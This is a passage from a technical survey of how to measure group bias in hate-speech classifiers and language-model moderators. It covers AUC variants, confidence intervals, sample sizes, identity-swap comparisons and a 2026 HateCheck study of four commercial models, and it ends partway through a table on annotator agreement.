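Pinned AUC can hide a bias when the balance of toxic and harmless comments differs between groups, as several of the same researchers explained in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019). This happens because the mixture contains four kinds of pairs, and the balance determines how much each kind counts. Suppose a model scores comments about a group too high, and half of the comments in the general sample are toxic. The next table uses invented figures to compare a group where 50 percent of comments are toxic with one where 90 percent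 are.

| Toxic comment from | Harmless comment from | Chance of correct order | Share of pairs at 50% toxic | Share of pairs at 90% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| group | group | 0.95 | 25.0% | 10.7% |
| group | general sample | 1.00 | 25.0% | 53.6% |
| general sample | group | 0.60 | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| general sample | general sample | 0.95 | 25.0% | 29.8% |
| **Pinned AUC** | | | **0.88** | **0.96** |

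The model orders each kind of pair equally well in both cases, yet pinned AUC rises from 0.88 to 0.96 because the pairs that reveal the bias have become rare. Dixon and colleagues' test set didn't expose this problem because it was built from templates filled with every identity term, which gave each term the same balance. In real comments the balance varies widely, so the classifier would appear to work better for a group that attracts a lot of abuse.

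Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, solved this by reporting kinds of pairs separately. They call comments that don't mention the group the background. With *D⁺* and *D⁻* for toxic and harmless background comments, and *D⁺g* and *D⁻g* for those about the group, the three measures are:

- subgroup AUC = AUC(*D⁻g* + *D⁺g*)
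- BPSN AUC = AUC(*D⁺* + *D⁻g*), for "background positive, subgroup negative"
- BNSP AUC = AUC(*D⁻* + *D⁺g*), for "background negative, subgroup positive"

A low BPSN means harmless comments about the group often score higher than toxic comments about other things, which leads to false flags. A low BNSP means toxic comments about the group often score lower than harmless background comments, which leads to missed abuse. A low subgroup AUC means the model separates toxic from harmless comments about the group poorly.

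In an invented example, a classifier gives two harmless background comments scores of 0.1 and 0.3, and two toxic ones 0.7 and 0.9. Among comments that mention the group, two harmless ones score 0.4 and 0.8, and two toxic ones score 0.85 and 0.95. Both toxic comments about the group score higher than both harmless ones, so subgroup AUC is 1. They also score higher than the harmless background comments, so BNSP is 1. BPSN compares toxic background comments with harmless comments that mention the group. The toxic comment at 0.7 scores below the harmless one at 0.8, so three of the four pairs are in the right order and BPSN is 0.75. The classifier is therefore likely to flag harmless comments that mention the group.

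With many groups, three scores each become hard to read. *HateXplain* (2020), which introduced the dataset behind one of the models that Grace and colleagues tested, combines the scores for *N* groups with a power mean:

(Σ *mₛᵖ* / *N*)^(1/*p*)

Here *mₛ* is the score for group *s*. A negative *p* gives the worst groups more weight. If six groups have an AUC of 0.9 and one has 0.6, the ordinary mean is 0.86, while the power mean with *p* = −5 is 0.79. The combined score is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't show which group a model does poorly on.

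### When to test at a fixed threshold

All three AUCs depend only on the order of the scores, so they can miss a bias that matters at a particular threshold. Borkan and colleagues describe a small shift in which comments about one group score slightly higher than others, but never enough to change the order of a toxic and a harmless comment. For example, harmless comments might score up to 0.5 if they mention the group and up to 0.3 otherwise, while all toxic comments score at least 0.7. All three AUCs are then perfect. A platform with a threshold of 0.6 would make no mistakes, but one with a threshold of 0.4 would wrongly flag only comments about that group.

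Borkan and colleagues' average equality gap can detect this kind of shift. For toxic comments it is

½ − P(a background comment outscores one about the group)

and there is a matching version for harmless comments. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither set tends to score higher. But it can't detect every problem either. If a group's scores have the same average as the background scores but are more spread out, none of the five measures may show a bias, even though more of the group's harmless comments may cross a given threshold.

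The right test therefore depends on how a platform uses the scores. If it removes every post that scores above a fixed threshold, the relevant figures are each group's recall and specificity at that threshold. Recall and specificity are also the relevant figures for a language model that returns only a label. Threshold-free measures are suitable for comparing models before anyone has chosen a threshold, or for evaluating a service that ranks posts for human review.

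Dixon and colleagues show that the harm from a biased model can depend on how its scores are used. If a model scores all comments containing "gay" too high and a website removes high-scoring comments, the bias harms people who want to discuss gay issues. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others, and people who write about other subjects wait longer. If the moderators publish all comments in one batch, the same bias may not harm any commenters.

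### How precise a slice score is

A score on a small slice can be far from the classifier's true rate on texts of that kind. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the sampling were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

The familiar method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but it breaks down on small slices and on scores close to 0 or 100 percent. As *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out, the interval shrinks to nothing when a model gets every question right, as if there were no uncertainty left. The Wilson interval handles these cases much better, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends it for yes-or-no outcomes after comparing several methods on small test sets. For a score *p* on *n* texts, with *z* = 1.96, it is:

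(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The table applies it to four results from HateCheck and COLD.

| Slice and classifier | Correct | Score | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless words that look like slurs, BERT (Davidson) | 20 of 30 | 67% | 49–81% |
| Inoffensive with distancing, HASOC model | 4 of 6 | 67% | 30–90% |
| Reclaimed "bitch", BERT (Davidson) | 15 of 15 | 100% | 80–100% |
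| Implicit derogation, BERT (Davidson) | 100 of 140 | 71% | 63–78% |

The first two scores are identical, but the second could come from a classifier that is nearly always right or from one that is usually wrong. A percentage alone doesn't show this, so a report should always give the counts.

Readers can also use counts to catch mistakes. Palmer and colleagues report that their OLID-2019 model flagged 77 percent of the inoffensive posts with distancing. There are only six such posts, and the nearest possible shares are 67 and 83 percent, so the reported figure must be an error. It has almost no effect on the model's total.

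### How many texts a comparison needs

Comparing two slices takes more data than scoring one, because both scores are uncertain. To detect a difference between true rates *p₁* and *p₂*, each slice needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)) / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

texts. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a real gap. For rates of 80 and 90 percent, the result is

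7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196

or about 200 texts per slice, in line with Sabadin and colleagues' estimate. Separating 80 from 85 percent takes about 900. Halving the gap requires roughly four times as many texts.

These numbers refer only to texts with the relevant gold label. If a tenth of the posts about a group are hateful, comparing recall requires collecting 2,000 posts about that group to get 200 hateful ones. In the 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues, 0.29 percent of tweets in ordinary Twitter traffic were hateful. At that rate, finding 200 hateful tweets against all groups combined would take about 69,000 tweets.

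HateCheck's 325 hateful cases per group would be enough to detect a ten-point gap in recall at these rates, but its 96 harmless cases would be too few to detect a similar gap in specificity, since distinguishing 80 from 70 percent takes about 290 cases. However, the formula assumes that the two slices contain unrelated texts. HateCheck uses the same sentences for every group, so an analyst can compare the groups sentence by sentence, which usually requires fewer cases.

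Group labels can be scarce too. In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, Ethayarajh (2020) notes that most language datasets don't record attributes such as gender, and proposes annotating only a sample and putting bounds on the bias estimated from it. This saves annotation work, but estimates from a small sample are still imprecise.

### Cases from the same template

The Wilson interval also assumes that the texts are independent, but cases from the same template are not. If a classifier mislabels "I'd rather die than date" with one group's name, it will often mislabel the same sentence about the other six. A slice of 140 HateCheck cases may contain only 20 different sentences, each repeated with seven group names.

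How much this matters depends on ρ, the correlation between results for cases from the same template. With *m* cases per template, the effective sample size is approximately

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If results within a template were uncorrelated, the 140 cases of implicit derogation would have an effective sample size of 140 and an interval of 63 to 78 percent. If the seven cases from each template always succeeded or failed together, the effective sample size would be 20 and the interval 50 to 86 percent. The true uncertainty is between these two extremes.

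Resampling by template, a form of the bootstrap, accounts for this without an estimate of ρ. The analyst draws templates at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original slice, keeps all the cases from each one, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the scores form the interval. Wang and Song resampled 2,000 times for each comparison between groups. For one model, they found that changing only the group's name changed the label on 10.5 percent of hateful templates, with an interval from 7.4 to 13.8 percent.

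*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models playing games, found that intervals from resampling whole groups of related trials were wider than Wilson intervals by a median factor of 4.1. Template-based tests of hate speech won't necessarily show the same ratio, but the study shows that relying on a raw count of cases can make results look much more precise than they are.

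Real posts can also be related, because several may come from the same user, thread or event, such as COLD's tweets about a television cooking contest. The analyst should then resample users or threads rather than posts. This works poorly with only a handful of users or threads, because so few can't represent the variety of the rest.

### Many slices at once

A slice analysis makes many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. If a classifier performed equally well on all 29 HateCheck functionalities and an analyst tested each against the average with a 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

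1 − 0.95²⁹ ≈ 77%

if the tests were independent. Splitting every functionality by seven target groups would give 203 tests and about ten false alarms.

The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 29 tests, a gap counts as significant only if a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than 0.17 percent of the time. This makes real gaps harder to detect, so detecting a difference between 80 and 90 percent takes about 400 texts per slice instead of 200.

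That strictness makes sense if one false alarm would do serious harm, for example in a public accusation that a service discriminates. A developer looking for weaknesses to investigate may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps below a chosen level, here 0.05. The developer ranks the *m* tests from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the last one whose p-value is no more than 0.05 × rank / *m*, and reports that gap and all those ranked before it. An analyst can also make fewer comparisons by deciding in advance which slices matter most and treating the others as leads to check on new data.

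### The spread between groups

Reports often summarise performance across groups by the gap between the best and worst scores. On average, this overstates the true gap, because chance probably raised the best score a little and lowered the worst. Suppose a classifier's true recall is 80 percent for hate against each of seven groups. With 50 independent hateful texts per group, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured recall is about 15 points, and with 325 texts per group it is still about 6.

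Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six ways to summarise the spread between groups, including the best-to-worst gap, and found that all of them overstated it in simulations. For the variance, they give the exact size of the error:

expected measured variance = true variance + average of *σₖ*²

where *σₖ*² is the sampling variance of group *k*'s score. The smaller the groups, the larger the second term. A classifier can therefore seem more biased by language than by age just because the test set divides people into 40 languages but only 15 age bands. A developer might respond by retraining it for fairness and make it less accurate for everyone, with no real disparity to fix.

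The correction is to subtract the average sampling variance and replace any negative result with zero. Suppose four groups have 50 hateful texts each, and a classifier's recall on them is 70, 78, 82 and 90 percent. The variance of these scores is 69.3 squared percentage points. Each group's sampling variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/50, which averages 31.0:

69.3 − 31.0 = 38.3

The standard deviation between groups falls from 8.3 to 6.2 points, so there still seems to be a difference, but a smaller one.

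An interval around this estimate requires a second correction. Each bootstrap sample adds its own random variation to the variation already in the data, so the analyst has to subtract about twice as much from each bootstrap estimate. In Lum and colleagues' simulations with 100 groups that all had the same true performance, 95 percent intervals included the true variance of zero more than 99 percent of the time with the second correction and never without it. When the groups' true performance differed, the corrected intervals included the true variance 93 to 95 percent of the time.

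The method was also tried on a model that predicts income from US census data. The uncorrected intervals indicated that recall differed by race and by age. After the correction, the data were compatible with no difference. That does not prove that the model treats the groups equally, because some groups were too small to reveal much.

The correction assumes that each group has its own independent texts, but HateCheck uses the same 421 template sentences for every group, so a difficult sentence lowers all the scores together and creates no gap. Perspective's seven scores vary much less than the formula predicts from chance alone, and subtracting the full sampling variance would also remove real differences. Resampling the templates is the better method when groups share them.

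### Pooling small slices

Some slices will stay small however hard researchers look for examples. One solution is to merge slices that share the feature being studied. COLD has 19 offensive posts with distancing alone and 31 with both distancing and a nominalization. The OLID-2019 model caught 13 of the 19, for an interval of 46 to 85 percent. Adding the other 31 gives 36 of 50 and an interval of 58 to 83 percent. The merged estimate is more precise, but it no longer measures the model's performance on distancing alone, since the nominalization may be why the model caught some of the posts.

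Partial pooling keeps the slices separate but moves each score towards the average, and moves small slices the most. Lum and colleagues point to random-effects models, the statistical family behind this approach, as an established way to estimate variation between groups. In a simple version, the adjusted score for slice *k* is

*wₖ* × own score + (1 − *wₖ*) × average score

*wₖ* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σₖ*²)

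where *τ*² is the corrected variance between groups. In the example with four groups, *τ*² is 38.3 and the group with 70 percent recall has a sampling variance of 42. Its weight is 0.48, so its adjusted recall is about 75 percent. If the same 70 percent came from 400 texts, the weight would be 0.88 and the adjusted recall about 71 percent.

On average, adjusted scores are closer to the true values than raw scores are, and they keep tiny slices from filling both ends of a ranking. But partial pooling assumes that an unusual score in a small slice is probably due to chance, so it can also hide a serious failure on a rare kind of abuse. Reports should therefore give the raw counts next to the adjusted score, and a bad score on a small slice is a reason to collect more examples. Pooling hateful slices with acceptable ones makes no sense, because the first are scored by recall and the second by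 specificity, which have no common average.

### Choosing which texts to query

An auditor of a commercial service may have plenty of labelled texts but a limited number of queries. Hartmann and colleagues estimate the AUC gap between two groups with an active method, which chooses each batch of texts based on what is still uncertain after the previous answers.

The auditor first sends a small sample of texts from both groups to the service and records the scores. The auditor then trains two small BERT models to roughly reproduce those scores, one while maximizing the AUC gap between the groups and the other while minimizing it. The two resulting gaps are the ends of the range that fits the evidence. Next, the auditor queries the service with the texts on which the two models disagree most, adds the new scores and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

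The savings depend on the precision required and on the system under test. The table gives the average number of queries needed to bring the error below each of two levels. The hate speech classifier is the one the researchers deliberately biased, and its true gap is about 0.14. The second test used GPT-4.1-mini to infer people's occupations from short biographies, and the gaps between men and women were at most about 0.045.

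| System | Allowed error in AUC gap | Active method | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini on biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini on biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row is therefore a best case, from a system with an unusually large bias. On GPT-4.1-mini, the method was less accurate than ordinary sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries. The range is also not a guaranteed confidence interval. It contained the true gap more than 95 percent of the time for the hate speech classifier but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which differs much more from the small BERT models. Retraining those models after every batch also takes considerable computing power, which may cost an independent auditor more than the method saves on queries.

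Hartmann and colleagues use the difference in subgroup AUC, which has the weakness shown by the "tall" and "short" example. If a service gives higher scores to all comments about one group but still ranks them correctly within the group, the difference will be zero. They suggest the method could also estimate gaps in true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold, which would suit a platform that removes posts automatically, but their experiments don't test this.

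## Separating the group named from the wording around it

A gap that is too large to be chance is still only a difference between two sets of texts. Texts about different groups also differ in wording, topic and difficulty, and a classifier may be reacting to any of these. Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of blunt insults and 50 percent of insinuations, whichever group they attack. If 80 percent of the attacks on group A are blunt but only 40 percent of those on group B, its recall is

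group A: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

group B: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%

The groups' names play no part in this 18-point gap, so retraining the classifier to treat the names alike would not close it.

Real hate speech varies by target. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) used four English datasets that record who each text attacks to build a separate collection for each of ten groups. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each collection and tested it on all ten. F1 on the hateful class was often above 70 when the training and test texts attacked the same group, and below 40 when they didn't.

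Models did better on groups similar in kind to those they were trained on. Models trained on hate about race or religion did particularly badly on hate about gender and sexuality. Whether a group was socially dominant or marginalised mattered less. Vocabulary helps explain this. Most of the words typical of each collection were names and slurs, but "oven" and "gas" were typical of antisemitic posts, "bomb" of posts about Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" of posts about LGBTQ+ people. A model trained on hate against Muslims has had little chance to learn the antisemitic use of "oven".

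The collections ranged from 1,816 training texts for Christians to 27,960 for women, so some of the failures could come from too little data. Yoder and colleagues doubt that size had much influence, because models trained on small collections still did well on similar groups.

Balancing a test set removes differences in prevalence between groups, but not differences in wording. *Navigating the digital spectrum* used 666 hateful and 666 non-hateful texts for each group, drawn from Yoder and colleagues' data. All eight models had their best AUC on texts about LGBTQ+ people or Christians and their worst on texts about women or Black people, but the texts about women may have been harder to classify. According to the paper, a stronger claim about fairness would require matched examples.

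### Swapping the name

An identity-controlled comparison keeps the sentence the same and changes only the group named. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a toxicity model that rated "Some people are gay" 98 percent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 percent. The difference in ratings must come from the group named, because the sentences are otherwise identical.

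One measure is the average absolute difference between a text's score and the scores of versions that name a different group. It needs no gold labels, but it doesn't show which group a model treats worse, and a model that gives every version the same wrong score gets a perfect result.

Wang and Song count errors instead. For template *t* and group *g*, *eₜg* is 1 if the model labels the sentence wrongly and 0 if it labels it correctly. With |*T*| templates and |*G*| groups, the excess error of group *g* is

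Δ*g* = (1/|*T*|) Σₜ ( *eₜg* − (1/(|*G*| − 1)) Σ*ₕ≠g* *eₜₕ* )

For each template, the formula takes the error for one group and subtracts the average error for the other groups on the same sentence. It then averages these differences over all templates. The result is an excess false negative rate for hateful templates and an excess false positive rate for non-hateful ones.

An invented example has four hateful templates and three groups:

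| Template | Women | Muslims | Immigrants | Result for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed | caught | caught | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 2 | missed | missed | caught | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 3 | caught | caught | missed | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| 4 | missed | missed | missed | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The results for women add up to 1, and dividing by four gives an excess false negative rate of 25 percentage points. Template 4 contributes nothing because the model misses it for every group. Muslims and immigrants each have an excess of −12.5 points. The groups' values always add up to zero, so a negative value may mean only that the model does worse on some other group.

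Because every group appears in every template, subtracting the other two groups' average ordinary miss rate (50 percent) from the rate for women (75 percent) gives the same answer. Using sentences that are identical apart from the group named controls for wording, and the formula would not do this if the rest of the wording differed.

### Four language models in 2026

Wang and Song ran HateCheck on four commercial language models on 24 and 25 September 2026. They prompted the models for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason, without defining hate speech. To compare groups, they used the 421 templates that HateCheck fills with each of its seven groups in turn. Of these templates, 325 are hateful.

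The table gives each model's balanced accuracy on all of HateCheck and its excess false negative rate for two groups, in percentage points with 95 percent intervals.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Women | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
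| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

Hy4's excess for women is about 27 of the 325 hateful templates. With 28 comparisons (seven groups for each of four models), a gap as small as GLM's could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gaps in Hy4 and DeepSeek.

Models with higher overall accuracy did not reliably have smaller gaps. MiniMax had the lowest balanced accuracy and the smallest gap for women, while DeepSeek had the highest accuracy and the second-largest gap.

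Many of the sentences Hy4 missed were blunt. The 32 it missed about women spanned 13 functionalities and included eight that expressed explicit dislike, nine with altered spellings, and plain insults such as "Women are just so sickening."

One of the BERT models in the original HateCheck tests also did worst on women, by a much wider margin. Because the weakness has persisted, Wang and Song conclude that it is structural. MiniMax is evidence that language models can avoid it.

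### The reasons the models gave

To see how the group named affected the models' reasoning, Wang and Song compared each model's explanation for a hateful sentence it had missed with its explanations for the versions about other groups that it had labelled correctly. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" non-hateful, describing it as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". It labelled the same sentence about trans people hateful, saying that the sentence expressed "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group".

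The next table counts templates that the model missed for one group but labelled correctly for others. A reason counts as personal if it describes the sentence as not targeting a protected group, as a private feeling, or as an attack on an individual. A template counts as a contrast if the reason for the missed version was personal and at least one reason for a correctly labelled version mentioned protected status.

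| Model and group | Missed templates | Personal reasons, missed versions | Personal reasons, correct versions | Contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, women | 16 | 56% | 7% | 9 |
| GLM, women | 6 | 67% | 6% | 4 |
| Hy4, women | 30 | 73% | 4% | 22 |
| Hy4, immigrants | 15 | 60% | 5% | 9 |
| MiniMax, women | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Hy4 often misclassified hostility towards immigrants as political commentary. For example, it labelled a claim that letting more immigrants into government would ruin the country as commentary on immigration policy.

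A program sorted the reasons by searching for set phrases. The description of the search includes "toward a woman" as a sign of a personal reason but lists no equivalent for the other groups, such as "toward a Muslim", so some of the contrast for women may come from the coding. The coding probably isn't the main cause, because the same search found a similar contrast for immigrants. Having people read the reasons without knowing which group each one concerned would show whether the coding contributed.

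The reasons are also weak evidence of what caused the labels. A language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. The prompt here listed the label before the reason, so a model that answered in that order had already produced its label when it generated the reason. Wang and Song therefore treat the reasons as stated criteria and don't claim that they reveal how the models work internally. These criteria still matter in practice, because a moderator who sees "personal dislike" next to a post may decide to leave it up.

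### Adding a definition

The models might have missed the hate because the prompt didn't specify that sex is a protected characteristic. Wang and Song therefore added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex and gender identity among the protected characteristics, to the prompt and repeated the test on all 2,947 sentences from the shared templates.

| Excess false negative rate | Without definition | With definition | Change |
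|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4, women | 8.3 | 6.7 | −1.5 (−3.7 to 0.5) |
| DeepSeek, women | 4.4 | 2.6 | −1.8 (−4.1 to 0.5) |
| Hy4, immigrants | 2.9 | 6.7 | +3.8 (1.8 to 6.1) |

The definition didn't close the gap for women in either model. Whether it helped at all is less clear, since both intervals include zero and a fairly large improvement. DeepSeek's missed templates about women fell from 16 to 9, while Hy4's fell only from 30 to 27. GLM's gap barely changed.

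DeepSeek gave the same kind of reason as before for most of the remaining misses. Given the definition, it classified a threat to murder "that woman" as targeting her as an individual, not as a member of a protected group. That reading is defensible on its own, but the model labeled the same threat hateful for all six other groups.

The definition made Hy4 worse on sentences about immigrants. HateCheck includes immigrants under national origin, but the definition mentions only "national or ethnic origin". Hy4 missed 13 sentences it had previously caught, on the grounds that the definition didn't list immigrants as a protected group. A developer who changed the prompt to protect women better and checked only the results for women would not have noticed these errors.

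### False flags that came from the test set

The same study found the opposite pattern in false positives, where most gaps between groups shrank when the groups were compared on the same sentences. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the non-hateful cases about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. On the 96 non-hateful templates that all groups share, its excess false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with an interval of 0.2 to 7.8.

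Much of the raw gap arose because HateCheck has reclaimed slurs for only some groups. An imaginary classifier that flags every reclaimed slur and makes no other mistakes illustrates the effect. The table combines Willats and colleagues' counts of non-hateful cases with the number of reclaimed slurs for each group, with slurs assigned to groups based on the words themselves.

| Group | Non-hateful cases | Reclaimed slurs | Raw false positive rate | Excess on shared templates |
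|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 178 | 47 | 26% | 0 |
| Black people | 125 | 19 | 15% | 0 |
| Women | 136 | 15 | 11% | 0 |
| Disabled people | 111 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Muslims | 111 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Immigrants | 106 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Trans people | 106 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

This classifier ignores the groups' names altogether, yet its raw rates suggest a strong bias against gay people.

GLM was less extreme. Of its 13 false flags on cases about Black people, eight involved reclaimed slurs. The other five are too few to explain with any confidence. The 96 shared templates are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the group name itself.

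A gap that disappears in a controlled comparison can still harm people. GLM wrongly flagged eight reclaimed uses of the n-word, about 42 percent of them. The controlled comparison leaves these cases out because they have no counterpart for most other groups, but leaving them out does not help a Black user whose post a platform removes. The controlled result is useful for choosing a repair, because it suggests that the developer should work on how the model handles reclaimed slurs rather than on how it reacts to the words "Black people".

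Shared templates leave out most group-specific language, so a model could show no excess error for any group on them and still miss most of the abuse particular to one group. An analyst therefore needs the raw error rates on realistic posts to estimate whom the errors affect, and the controlled rates to learn whether the group's name is a cause.

Errors that are equally common for every group can also have unequal effects. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 cases of counter-speech that quote hate, and these errors were spread evenly across the groups. If people who receive more abuse also write more replies that quote it, the classifier will wrongly flag more of their posts.

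### When a swap changes the meaning

Swapping one group's name for another is a fair test only if the correct label stays the same. Garg and colleagues contrast "That's so gay", which people often use as an insult, with "That's so straight", which they don't. A classifier should probably score these two sentences differently. Stereotypes cause the same problem because a sentence that invokes a stereotype of one group may make no sense about another.

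Changing the group named in a comment can change whether the comment is toxic. Garg and colleagues expect this to happen less often in harmless comments than in toxic ones, so they score the two kinds separately and concentrate on the harmless ones. By that reasoning, comparisons of missed hate, where Wang and Song found their clearest gaps, need more care than comparisons of harmless comments wrongly flagged.

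HateCheck reduces the risk because Röttger and colleagues had annotators check every version of each sentence. But two sentences can have the same gold label even if it fits one more clearly than the other. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, whereas "that Muslim" draws attention to the person's religion. A threat against "that woman" is therefore easier to read as a private quarrel, and the models often treat it as one.

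This may explain part of the gap for women, but it can't explain misses such as "Women are just so sickening." HateCheck labels each hateful case as aimed at a group in general or at individuals, so an analyst could calculate the excess error separately for each. The phrasing would be the likely cause if the gap appeared only in sentences about individuals, but the models would have a broader problem if it also appeared in statements about women in general.

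Some swaps keep the label but produce implausible sentences. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) combined each of 125 groups with the same list of hostile phrases, which gave 958,500 sentences. One of the phrases, an order to go back to where they came from, is familiar abuse when it targets immigrants but odd when it targets Boomers or white-collar workers. A model may score the odd version lower because it is implausible, so the difference doesn't necessarily reflect how the model treats the group.

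### Template sentences and real comments

Even when every swap is fair, the result may depend on how the templates are worded. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates from earlier studies without changing their meaning and measured bias again on four language tasks. Measured bias fell by as much as 81 percent and rose by as much as 162 percent. An excess error of 8.3 points is therefore a result about these 325 templates, and its interval accounts for sampling other templates like them but not for another author's style. Rewording the templates and repeating the test would show how much the gap depends on the phrasing.

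Swapping the group is harder in real comments because references to it can run through the whole text. Replacing "Christians" with "Jews" in "Christians go to church" also requires changing "church" to "synagogue". In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite comments from CivilComments with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". Software filtered the results, and people then checked that each rewrite was fluent, no longer referred to the group, deserved the same label and kept a similar meaning.

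In one example, a comment about headscarves and Muslim women became a comment about yarmulkes and Jewish men. The new comment reads naturally, but it changes the sex of the people as well as their religion, so a difference in score could come from either. Rewritten comments bring back some of the confounding that templates remove. Fryer and colleagues also looked only for comments wrongly flagged, so their experiment doesn't test whether the method can reveal hateful comments that a classifier misses.

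Researchers can use each method to check the other. If a model classifies sentences that mention women differently in both templates and rewritten comments, the wording of one set of sentences is unlikely to be the reason.

### Which models the results cover

Wang and Song's study tested four models in English. All four come from Chinese providers, so the study provides no direct evidence about current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The results also come from particular model versions and prompts, and a provider can change a model at any time.

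Fasching and Lelkes included Western systems, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that scores varied between sentences that were identical except for the group named. For the language models, the score at which a sentence counted as hate also varied with the group, so two sentences about different groups could have the same score but receive different labels.

This makes it unlikely that only Chinese models react to the group's name. But Fasching and Lelkes don't report whether the Western models miss more hate against women than against other protected groups. Their 125 groups include slurs and unprotected groups such as "the elite", for which a lower hate score may be correct. The models they tested are also now old. Running the same 421 templates on current Western models would test this directly.

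## When the labels or the definition cause the error

Swapping one group's name for another shows whether the name affects a classifier, but the resulting scores, like all slice scores, depend on the gold labels being correct. A low score means that the classifier's predictions often differ from the labels. The classifier or the labels may be wrong, or the test data may have been labeled under a different definition of abuse from the classifier's training data.

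### Two definitions of abuse

HateCheck labels "You make me sick" non-hateful, but OLID counts any insult, threat or profanity as offensive, so a model trained on OLID should flag it. HateCheck's 1,165 non-hateful cases include 65 of abuse aimed at individuals, 62 of abuse aimed at unprotected groups such as capitalists, and 100 of harmless profanity. A classifier that followed OLID's definition perfectly would flag all 227 and so get almost a fifth of the non-hateful cases wrong.

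Different definitions don't explain every error of this kind. Röttger and colleagues trained the Davidson BERT model to treat merely offensive tweets as non-hateful, in line with HateCheck's definition, and it still labelled only 27.7 percent of the abuse of individuals correctly. Abuse of individuals or unprotected groups also made up only 87 of the Davidson model's 746 false flags and 33 of Perspective's 603. Most of the others were on counter-speech, negated hate, and neutral or positive statements about a group, which hardly any definition would count as hateful.

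### Errors that every model shares

Definitions seem to matter more for newer models, which make fewer plain mistakes. Wang and Song counted the HateCheck cases that all four of their language models got wrong and compared the count with the number expected by chance. If each of four models mislabelled 20 percent of the cases in a functionality, and their errors were unrelated, all four would be wrong on 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent, of those cases. The same calculation with the models' actual error rates in each functionality gives about 2.7 shared errors. All four models were wrong on 26 cases, 9.5 times as many, with an interval of 5.7 to 15.8.

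Of the 26 cases, 24 were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage." The prompt used the term "hate speech" without defining it, and the models apparently applied a broader definition than HateCheck's. A platform might well prefer the models' labels. For example, HateCheck labels "She should be killed" non-hateful, but a moderator would probably remove it as a threat.

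The ratio alone would not have suggested that the definition caused the errors, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, and some cases are harder than others in the same functionality. The evidence for this comes from reading the 26 cases. A stronger test would be to put HateCheck's definition in the prompt and check whether the errors disappear. Wang and Song added the definition, but only for sentences that name a protected group, so their experiment did not cover abuse of individuals.

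The comparison also covered film reviews that crowd workers had edited to reverse the sentiment. All four models were wrong on 170 texts, compared with an expected 0.14. Nearly half were negative reviews edited to be positive, and the reasons the models gave were leftover criticism or sarcasm. Some of those edits may not have reversed the sentiment, in which case the labels are wrong. Texts that several good models all get wrong are therefore a sensible place to start looking for bad labels.

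### Accuracy where annotators agree

If a dataset includes each annotator's answer, an analyst can slice it by agreement. Grace and colleagues did this for their RoBERTa model on COLD.

| Annotators' answers on offensiveness | Posts | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 1,431 | 1,004 | 70.2% |
| Two against one | 585 | 292 | 49.9% |

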